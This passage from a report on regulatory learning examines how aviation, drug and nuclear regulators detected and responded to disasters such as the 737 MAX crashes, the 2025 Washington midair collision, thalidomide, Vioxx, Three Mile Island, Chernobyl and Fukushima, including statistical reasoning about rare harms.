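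This reflected the long-standing difficulty of overseeing something more complicated than oneself. The FAA had delegated much of the MAX's certification to Boeing employees, and its specialists did not fully understand a change during development that made MCAS more powerful. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after China and the European Union had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. The revised software compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time they indicate a stall. Through 2025, Boeing's summary lists no MAX hull losses beyond those two crashes.

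### The 2025 collision: warnings already on file

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the first crash of an American passenger airliner since 2009 to kill more than one person.

This time the hazard was in the FAA's own records. In KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy says the FAA had collected reports of more than 80 serious close calls there between helicopters and airliners, and that her investigators were the first to draw attention to them. The board had also found in its preliminary report that, between 2011 and 2024, an airliner's collision-avoidance system told its pilots to evade a helicopter near the airport at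 least once a month. In over half of those encounters, the helicopter may have been above the altitude its route allowed, as the Black Hawk was on the night of the crash.

Controllers in the airport's tower had repeatedly raised concerns with the FAA about the helicopter route, which crossed the approach to one runway with at most 75 feet between them. The FAA was supposed to review such routes every year but produced no evidence that it had done so recently. The programmes that grew out of Flight 514 had solved the problem of collecting warnings, but the FAA still needed someone to review those warnings and the will to move a route.

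The NTSB adopted its findings in January 2026. According to CNN's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026), the probable cause centred on the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review the data or act on recommendations. The board also blamed the habit of relying on pilots to see and avoid each other. One controller was covering two positions that night, and the Army had not trained its pilots on the margin of error of their altimeters.

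AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* explains that the jet's collision-avoidance system worked as designed, but did not order an evasive manoeuvre because of its altitude limits. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerts. The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

The FAA altered the helicopter routes within weeks, and Fox 5 DC's *DC plane crash caused by improper training, safety measures* (2026) lists fewer hourly arrivals, restrictions on helicopters and a requirement that they broadcast their position among the agency's changes. Congress has been much slower to act on the wider remedy, a system called ADS-B In that shows pilots the aircraft around them. Aircraft in busy airspace already have to broadcast their position, but they don't have to carry equipment to receive other aircraft's broadcasts.

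The Senate unanimously passed a bill requiring it, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025. Homendy told senators that the crash would not have happened if the bill had been law, according to Roll Call's *Panels unveil aviation safety text as House sets vote on Senate bill* (2026). The Pentagon endorsed the bill, then withdrew its support days before the House voted, citing costs and security risks. The bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed.

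In April 2026 the House passed a broader bill of its own, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that the victims' families objected to the bill's reliance on technology that was not ready for sale. They said operators would ask for waivers and Congress would come under pressure to delay.

After seven months of negotiation, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced on 17 November 2026 that the House and Senate had agreed to require the receiving equipment on airliners and other civilian aircraft. Nearly 22 months after the collision, the requirement was not yet law. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash*, reported that the military provisions remained unresolved, though Cruz believed Congress could pass the bill by the end of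 the year.

### Which of the five conditions aviation meets

Aviation almost fully meets the first condition, survivability, because no crash threatens the FAA or the NTSB and one accident does not cause others elsewhere.

Crashes are also visible. Near misses become visible only because the industry protects people who report them and examines ordinary flights. The Washington collision exposed a gap in this system, because a warning in a database is not a visible failure until an overseer recognises it as one.

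Investigators can usually identify the cause of a crash. Flight recorders preserve the sequence of events, and engineers can test an explanation on the ground using identical aircraft. The NTSB is also separate from the FAA, which matters most when the cause lies with the regulator.

Commercial aviation used to learn from repeated crashes. As crashes became rare, near misses and routine data replaced them. This is possible because some 39 million flights a year produce many small errors for every large one.

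Aviation meets the last condition, correction in time, least reliably. An airworthiness directive can reach a whole fleet in days, but it helps only if the remedy is right, and the first remedy for the MAX was not. Installing new equipment across civilian and military fleets takes money and sometimes an act of Congress. Regulators can make up for much of the delay by grounding an aircraft, as they did with the MAX for 20 months, while passengers travel on other models.

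## Medicines: sulfanilamide, thalidomide and Vioxx

When a medicine injures people, the injury often looks like an illness they might have had anyway, so drug regulators can't rely on seeing their failures the way aviation authorities see a crash. Drug scandals have still given the United States one of its strongest preventive controls, a ban on selling a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged the evidence for it.

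### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the burden of proof

Sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, had been taken safely as tablets and powder. In 1937 a salesman for S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, reported that customers wanted a liquid version. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the firm's chief chemist found the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical that is used as antifreeze and destroys the kidneys. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments without testing whether it was poisonous. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

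Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage kidneys, but no law required the company to check, and selling a toxic drug was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

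This failure was easy to detect. Victims fell ill and died within about three weeks, many were children who had only a sore throat, and all had taken the same product. The first reports reached the American Medical Association about five weeks after the first shipments. According to the FDA, a bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years, and the deaths created an opportunity to pass it. Congress added a section on new drugs, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938.

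Before the 1938 act, the FDA had to find a bad product on the market and show that its maker had broken the law. The act moved the burden of proof to the maker, who had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This was an incomplete form of premarket approval, because the company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

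Premarket approval helps an overseer that knows less than the companies it oversees. The FDA can refuse a drug until the company produces evidence that changes the agency's mind. Refusal works against every way a drug could poison people, so the FDA does not have to foresee them all. In Ashby's table, refusal would be a column with nearly the same outcome in every row, but that outcome also keeps out drugs that would have helped.

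Testing before sale can miss rare harms. If none of the 3,000 patients in a company's trials suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n when there are no cases among n patients. At that rate, a drug taken by ten million people would harm 10,000 of them.

### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

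Thalidomide was a German sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. Its maker sold it in 46 countries from the late 1950s and advertised it as completely safe. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) puts the number of children born with severe malformations at over 10,000. The best-known defect was phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing, so a hand may grow almost directly from the shoulder.

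The FDA did not approve thalidomide for sale in those years. Frances Kelsey, the FDA physician in charge of the application, had read reports of nerve damage in patients and worried about effects in pregnancy, and she resisted pressure to approve it. The 1938 act therefore worked as intended, partly because doctors had already seen a milder harm. But the act barely regulated experimental use. The American company that wanted to sell thalidomide had already given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported babies with deformities.

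The law that followed began as an attempt to lower drug prices. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry, where witnesses claimed that companies patented minor variations on old drugs and sold them at high prices with exaggerated promises. His bill lacked support in the Senate. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, explains that Congress passed a heavily revised version after the thalidomide tragedy, with most of the provisions on price competition removed.

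President Kennedy signed the amendments in October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, submit their plans for human trials, and wait to sell the drug until the FDA had actually approved it. Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, describe the FDA that received these powers as "threadbare".

The new drug rules only partly addressed the causes of the scandal. Requiring proof of efficacy would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it was an effective sedative. The rules on trials did address how American women had come to take it. Better safety testing would have helped only with the right animals, because mice, the usual choice, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits and monkeys. Regulators later brought several species into drug testing.

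### The same number of extra cases

Even with thalidomide, doctors took about four years to find the cause of the birth defects. Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia identified it independently in 1961. It helped that the harm appeared within months, because the drug does its damage between about the 20th and 36th day after fertilisation. The defects were also so unusual that a doctor who saw several had good reason to look for a common cause.

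Suppose 100,000 people take each of two hypothetical drugs for a year, and each drug causes 50 extra cases of a condition. Pregnant women take the first, which causes a birth defect that otherwise affects 1 baby in 100,000. Older people take the second, which causes heart attacks, and about 800 of the 100,000 would have one in a year anyway.

| | Rare birth defect | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the drug | 1 | 800 |
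| Extra cases the drug causes | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 51 | 850 |
| Total compared with the expected number | 51 times | 1.06 times |

Anyone who counted the birth defects would suspect the first drug. The second could escape notice even if somebody counted every heart attack and knew the normal rate exactly, because a count that averages 800 reaches 850 by chance about 4% of the time. The first drug would produce about three affected babies among its first 6,000 users, and chance alone would produce at least three only about once in 30,000 tries. Equally strong evidence against the second drug would require about 500,000 users.

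Individual doctors have even less evidence. A doctor with 20 patients on the second drug would see a heart attack among them about once every six years, and would see about as many if they were not taking it.

### Vioxx: five years on the market

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was an arthritis painkiller that caused less stomach damage than older drugs. Merck sold it from May 1999 until September 2004. It raised the risk of heart attacks, but patients were often old and their arthritis could itself strain the heart, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack had little reason to blame the drug.

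The first strong evidence came from a clinical trial whose results the FDA received in June 2000. About 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. But no patients in the trial took a placebo, so the result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck and others favoured the second explanation. The label carried a warning from April 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug after a placebo-controlled trial of 2,586 patients, in which 45 on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, against 25 on placebo. By the definitions used for the other cases, the failure was partly visible in 2000, but attributing it to Vioxx took four more years.

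Regulators also look for harmful medicines by collecting reports of suspected harm from doctors and patients. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, searched the World Health Organization's collection of these reports and found that the first one linking Vioxx to a heart attack dated from late 2003. The collection eventually held 2,422 such reports, and 93% of them concerned heart attacks that happened before Vioxx was withdrawn but were reported only after the risk became public.

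Patadia and colleagues also searched health records from four European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks there were about 4.5 times as common while patients were taking Vioxx as when they were not. Their method did not adjust for differences between users and non-users, such as age and illness, so part of that gap may have had other causes.

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, repeated the exercise with British records and dealt with such differences in two ways. The first method compared patients who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, and it showed a clear link after three years of sales. The second compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with the same patient's earlier use, and it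 showed the link after two years. The second method exaggerates the risk when prescriptions are rising, as they usually are for a new drug, so the two-year estimate may be too short. In both reconstructions, the researchers also knew in advance which drug and which illness to examine. The FDA began building Sentinel, its own network for such searches, in 2008, and by 2016 it covered the records of 178 million people.

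### How many heart attacks

In the best-known estimate of the damage, published in *The Lancet* in 2005, David Graham of the FDA's drug safety office and his colleagues calculated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. About 44% of such cases are fatal nationally, so many of these patients probably died.

The estimate multiplies the amount of Vioxx that Americans took by the normal rate of heart attacks and by the increase in risk. Graham and colleagues got the increase from two Merck-sponsored trials, which suggested that the standard dose doubled the risk and the high dose multiplied it by five. The range from 88,000 to 140,000 comes almost entirely from using a low and a high figure for the normal rate, 7.9 and 12.4 per 1,000 people a year. It does not include the large uncertainty about the drug's effect.

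The same article reported a study of patients in California, which found smaller increases in risk when it compared Vioxx users with people who had stopped taking such painkillers. The risk was 1.23 times as high at the standard dose (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.71) and 3 times as high at the high dose, though the high-dose figure was based on only ten patients with heart disease. The same calculation with these two figures gives roughly 31,000 to 50,000 extra cases. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible worldwide total of 1.3 million, but this applies the excess from a three-year trial to all 80 million users, most of whom took the drug for much less time.

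Even the lowest of these totals is several hundred times the death toll of the elixir, which led to a new law within nine months.

### Harm in the next generation

Doctors in the United States prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women from 1938 to 1971 to prevent miscarriages. In the 1960s a few young women developed clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that is very rare at that age. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked these cases to DES that the women's mothers had taken while pregnant. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) puts most diagnoses in exposed daughters between the ages of 14 and 22. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a case report, gives the risk to each exposed daughter as about 1 in 750 and the number of mothers treated as an estimated two to four million.

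With a delay this long, even a regulator that acts at the first sign of harm acts much too late. If two to four million women took DES at a steady rate over 33 years, and the cancers appeared about 18 years after birth, then 1.1 to 2.2 million women had taken it before the first daughters could fall ill, and withdrawing the drug at that point could not have helped their children.

Doctors traced the cancer to DES because it was very rare in young women, and rarity had also helped them trace the harm from thalidomide. DES also seems to have slightly raised the daughters' risk of breast cancer, but that disease is so common that the increase alone would probably not have led anyone to a drug their mothers took decades earlier. Earlier research suggested that the raised risk of the rare cancer might persist, so White, Weir and colleagues (2022) followed the exposed generation into later life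 in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*.

### Deaths from delay

If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, its officials may have to face the victims' families at a congressional hearing. When it delays or rejects a drug that would have saved as many people, those patients die of their disease, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed. Critics of the FDA argue that scandals therefore push it towards too much caution.

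Suppose further testing of a new drug would take a year. Releasing the drug now would save 1,000 lives in that year if it is safe, and cause 10,000 deaths if it has a hidden flaw. To minimize expected deaths, the regulator should release it if the chance of a flaw is below about 9%. If the public notices every death the drug causes but only a tenth of the deaths from delay, a regulator trying to avoid blame will wait until the chance is below about 1%.

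The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the economic effects of the 1962 amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. His model, fitted to the years before the law and based mainly on the size of the drug market, predicted about 41 a year if nothing had changed. The United States also introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

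His model rests on only 15 yearly observations, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In the model, market conditions explain that earlier fall. The article also leaves drug safety aside, so its total omits the benefit of any disaster the law prevented. Defenders of regulation added that a free market in medicines works badly because buyers know too little. A 1977 article in *Regulation*, a magazine that the Cato Institute now publishes, pointed out that drug companies made bolder claims and gave fewer warnings in Latin America than in the United States, which had stricter rules.

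The complaint was still current in January 2026, when *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* called the 1938 and 1962 rules examples of "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that had made drug development inefficient.

Patients can sometimes make the harm caused by delay visible. In 1988 AIDS activists, many of them dying, protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious illness on early signs of benefit while the company continues testing.

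Vioxx also complicates the critics' argument, because the FDA had approved it and the harm still went largely unseen. No family could tell whether Vioxx had caused a particular heart attack, just as no family can tell whether a delayed drug would have saved a relative. A regulator that learns from scandals will tend to undercount both kinds of death, and can correct for this only by looking for them in trials and health records.

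## Nuclear power: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear regulators can notice a disaster more easily than drug regulators can, but they have very few disasters to learn from. Since commercial nuclear power began in the 1950s, severe accidents have happened at three sites: Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The reactor type and immediate cause were different at each site. In all three countries, somebody had already described the weakness that led to the accident.

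A reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam. Operators can stop the chain reaction by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep it going. The fuel still gives off heat as its radioactive products decay. This heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown and about 0.5% a day later, or about 15 megawatts in a large reactor. Water therefore has to keep flowing over the fuel for days. Without it, the fuel's metal cladding reacts with steam to make hydrogen, which can explode, and eventually the fuel melts.

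### Three Mile Island: a valve that had stuck before

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 in Pennsylvania stopped, and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened to let out the rising pressure, then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators believed the valve was shut because its light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

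Emergency pumps came on automatically. But the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure, and the operators had learned never to let the system fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer recording them fell over an hour behind and jammed at one point. Engineers who opened the reactor years later found that about half the core had melted.

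President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. Nearly all the dangerous material stayed inside the plant. About 7.5 million curies of radioactive iodine remained in the cooling loop, and no more than 17 curies reached the outside air.

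The commission also found that the same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also interfered with the emergency water because the water level was rising. They avoided a serious accident because the reactor was at only 9% power and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised the same problem, also without success.

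Such valves had stuck open nine times at the manufacturer's plants before 1979, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island judged that acting on the engineer's warning could have prevented the accident. The information existed, as it did before the 2025 collision near Washington, but nobody had the job of passing it on. The NRC had also focused mostly on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which is more dramatic but much less likely than a small leak.

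After the accident the NRC required evacuation plans, clearer control rooms, more realistic training and a direct signal of whether relief valves were open. In December 1979 the utilities set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years it sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other companies. INPO grades the plant and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

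Companies accepted this because one badly run plant could close all the others. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them hostages of each other. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which makes plants more willing to be frank, as confidentiality does for pilots who report near misses. It also means outsiders can't check how strict the grading is. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per plant in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. INPO, the NRC and the money utilities lose when a reactor stops all contributed to the decline, but nobody has separated their effects.

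### Chernobyl: a fault the designers knew about

Soviet RBMK reactors used graphite to slow the neutrons, which sustains the chain reaction, and water to carry away the heat. The water mostly absorbs neutrons, so when it boils the reaction can speed up, which makes more steam. In most Western reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so boiling damps the reaction.

The control rods made this worse. Each had a graphite section below its neutron-absorbing part, and when a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, so an emergency shutdown could raise the power there for a few seconds. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

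On 26 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether the turbine, as it spun down, could briefly run the cooling pumps after a loss of outside power. The reactor's power had dropped almost to nothing, and they could raise it only to 200 megawatts of heat, instead of the planned 700, even after pulling out nearly all the control rods. They went ahead with the test, and as the pumps slowed, more water turned to steam. The operators then triggered the emergency shutdown, the rods started down, and within seconds the reactor exploded.

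That August, Soviet experts told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the crew had committed an extremely unlikely combination of rule violations. They did not mention the fault in the rods. The agency's advisers found this account plausible but revised it in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Some of the supposed violations, such as running the reactor below 700 megawatts, had not been against the rules. The advisers still thought the crew had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot, but they now put much more of the blame on the design. They were not certain what started the surge but thought the rods were probably decisive.

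Soviet engineers had seen evidence of the danger before. In 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant showed that a local surge could damage an RBMK's core. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the effect of the rods. The chief design engineer wrote to the other RBMK plants and promised changes. He never made them, apparently because people thought the necessary conditions would never occur, but almost all of those conditions occurred at Chernobyl.

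The Leningrad accident led the authorities to require operators to shut down the reactor if the rods in the core fell below the equivalent of 15. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the staff at Chernobyl understood this as a way to keep power evenly spread. They did not know that pulling out too many rods also made the reactor more sensitive to steam, so the limit was easy to treat as a matter of convenience. The computer that calculated the number stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time. The crew went below the limit, probably without knowing the figure.

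The Soviet Union also had no independent regulator to insist on safety. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The IAEA also noted that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island about operator training and control rooms.

Officials blamed the crew in public while engineers changed the reactors. They added fixed neutron absorbers and richer fuel to weaken the effect of steam, replaced the control rods with a design that left no water at the bottom, and cut their insertion time to 12 seconds. They also installed 24 extra rods designed to halt a runaway reaction in under 2.5 seconds. A Soviet commission noted in 1991 that these changes did not fit the official explanation. Engineers who believed it would have retrained the operators and left the fault in place at every other RBMK.

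Operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989 as an international counterpart to INPO. Its members inspect one another's plants and share reports of incidents, at first even across the Iron Curtain. WANO can't shut down a plant, and it publishes little of what it finds.

### Fukushima: the wave in the files

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's Pacific coast. Suzuki (2026), in *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation*, traces what followed at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Transmission towers collapsed, cutting off outside power, and a tsunami came over the seawall and flooded the underground switchboard and emergency diesel generators. The plant now had no power, a condition called station blackout, and could not cool its reactors. Three reactors melted down within days, and hydrogen explosions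 wrecked several buildings.

When Japan's safety commission reviewed its design guidelines in 1990, it ruled that plants did not need to plan for long blackouts. According to Star Tribune's *Key findings* (2012), a parliamentary inquiry found that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since at least 2006 that a large tsunami could cause one. Both put off acting. In 2008 TEPCO's own staff calculated that a wave of more than 10 metres could reach the plant, which was designed for 5.7 metres. According to Greenpeace's *Lessons from Fukushima*, company officials dismissed the figure as unrealistic and told the regulator about it only four days before the earthquake.

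Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports the inquiry's explanation for this inaction. The regulator had told operators that they need not consider a blackout, then asked them to write the justification. The inquiry called this regulatory capture. *The Fukushima accident* (Banks, 2012) reports that the inquiry also concluded that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented".

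The case that Fukushima was preventable is stronger than most such verdicts, which are easy to reach afterwards because every large organisation has files full of warnings about things that never happened. Geologists had found sand that a tsunami in the year 869 had carried far inland, and the Onagawa plant, on the same coast and nearer the epicentre, stood high enough to survive the 2011 tsunami. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) argue in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that TEPCO's estimate of the largest likely wave contained errors that hardly any tsunami engineer would have made. Other countries had also acted on less evidence. *Why Fukushima was preventable* contrasts Japan with Europe, where operators strengthened their plants after a flood at a French one in 1999.

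The operators' decisions also mattered. At Fukushima Daini, a sister plant a few kilometres away that kept some outside power, staff checked that the next source of cooling water worked before they gave up the current one. Operators at Daiichi's Unit 3 shut down one system with no replacement ready, and the reactor went without water for more than six hours. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations judged this inappropriate in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012), even after allowing for the worse conditions at Daiichi.

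Japan shut down all its reactors, created a new regulator in 2012 and has since restarted only a minority of the 54 it had before the accident. TEPCO has been slower to change. A follow-up inquiry ten years after the accident, which International House of Japan (2026) published in English, described the company's reform as "still only midway".

In the United States the industry proposed a programme called FLEX, and in 2012 the NRC ordered plants to adopt measures of that kind. Each site now keeps portable pumps, generators and hoses protected from the hazards that could disable its fixed equipment, and two national depots can send more within about a day. The idea grew partly out of precautions American plants took after the attacks of 11 September 2001. France created a rapid-response force with its own equipment, and the European Union tested all its plants against floods, earthquakes and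 loss of power.

Unlike most of the reforms in this report, FLEX does not depend on predicting what will cause the next accident. A portable pump can cool a reactor whether a wave, a fire or an ice storm has cut the power, so American regulators could use FLEX in places that will never see a tsunami. FLEX still needs passable roads and a practised crew, and the industry has never had to use it in a disaster like Fukushima.

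### Learning between accidents

The nuclear industry has had too few accidents to estimate their risk from the record, so it relies mainly on probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, trace the combinations of later failures that would damage the core, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

A hypothetical plant loses grid power once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and in one of every ten blackouts the grid stays down until the batteries run out. If the generators fail independently, the yearly probability of core damage by this route is 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500,000. If a wave that comes once in 1,000 years would also drown the switchboards and both generators, the probability rises to roughly 1 in 1,000, because the generators no longer fail independently. Nearly all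 the risk then comes from the wave, which the engineers left out of their first estimate.

The first full assessment was the Reactor Safety Study, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in draft in 1974 and in final form in 1975. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers accepted the method but thought the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

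The accident supported the Reactor Safety Study's finding that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated, and could end just as badly. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island even argued that, on the study's figures, the country should have expected such an accident within the 400 reactor-years it had accumulated by then. But the study's headline estimate implies only about a 2% chance of a core melt over that many reactor-years. The commission was probably considering how often such a leak would start, and leaving out how often everything after it would also go wrong.

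The NRC began to use risk assessment seriously after the accident. It also started the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which examines real events that involved some of the failures that could lead to core damage. For each event, analysts calculate the chance that core damage would have followed, given the failures that occurred. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. By this method, the 1977 event at Davis-Besse had about a 7% chance of ending in core damage.

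Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of the accident rate before any accident has happened. Suppose a country has one precursor at 1 in 100 and twenty at 1 in 1,000 over 2,000 reactor-years. The total is 0.03 expected accidents, or about one per 67,000 reactor-years. The estimate depends on the risk model, so it leaves out any hazard the model omits.

The most serious accident precursor of recent decades also occurred at Davis-Besse. In March 2002 workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold the pressure, kept the reactor's water from escaping into the containment building. Analysts later put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

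The cracked nozzle and corroded vessel head at Davis-Besse were discovered 23 years after Three Mile Island, at a plant that both INPO and the NRC inspected regularly. French engineers had found a similar cracked nozzle in 1991, and the NRC had warned utilities about acid corrosion in 1988. In late 2001 the NRC drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year for an inspection, then agreed to let it run until February. A photograph from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the vessel. The reforms after Three Mile Island had focused on operators, valves and control rooms more than on the steel of the vessel head.

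### What three accidents can prove

The world's reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Accidents at three sites in that time amount to one per 6,700 reactor-years, or about one every 15 years for a fleet of some 440 reactors. If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over that period is 0.62 to 8.8.

| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
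|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years per accident site | 32,000 | 6,700 | 2,300 |
| Years between accident sites, with 440 reactors | 73 | 15 | 5 |

The ends of the interval differ by a factor of 14. Reform may have lowered the rate a good deal since 2011, but there have been too few accident-free years to confirm it. Even if the rate had not improved, the chance of no such accident between Fukushima and late 2026 would be better than one in three. The chance falls below 5% only after about 45 accident-free years. That calculation treats the old rate as exactly known. A test that allows for its uncertainty needs about 78 accident-free years from now.

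Statisticians also dispute the assumption of a constant accident rate. The economists Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2014) used a model that gives recent years more weight, and found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core melt in the following year tenfold. Under a constant rate, a third accident after two raises the estimate by about half. Their model responds faster both to real changes in safety and to chance.

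Because major nuclear accidents are rare, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette also counted smaller events, ranking about 175 incidents by cost. The rate of incidents costing over $20 million had fallen, most markedly after Chernobyl, and the typical incident had become less costly after Three Mile Island. But the largest incidents had become far more costly, and Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as all the others combined. Leaving aside any improvements since Fukushima, they estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years.

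Defenders of the industry reply that such work pools reactors that have little in common. Nobody in the West built anything like Chernobyl for commercial power, most plants do not face a tsunami, and an expensive incident may never have threatened the core. Defenders also object that the work leaves out the upgrades made since 2011, which were the point of the reforms. These objections are reasonable, but acting on them leaves even fewer accidents to count. Anyone who excludes Chernobyl as a Soviet design and Fukushima as a coastal plant is left with Three Mile Island and has to rely on risk models for the rest.

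### Loosening the American rules

The United States is loosening its nuclear rules openly, whereas in John Coffee's regulatory sine curve rules loosen quietly once the public stops watching. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports the order's main complaint, that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 but only two have entered commercial operation under the later rules.

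The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, points to urgent demand for electricity, partly from data centres for artificial intelligence. Supporters can also argue, much as critics of the FDA do about delayed drugs, that when a utility burns coal because it could not build a reactor, people die of air pollution and no inquiry follows. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, far more than even high estimates of deaths from Chernobyl.

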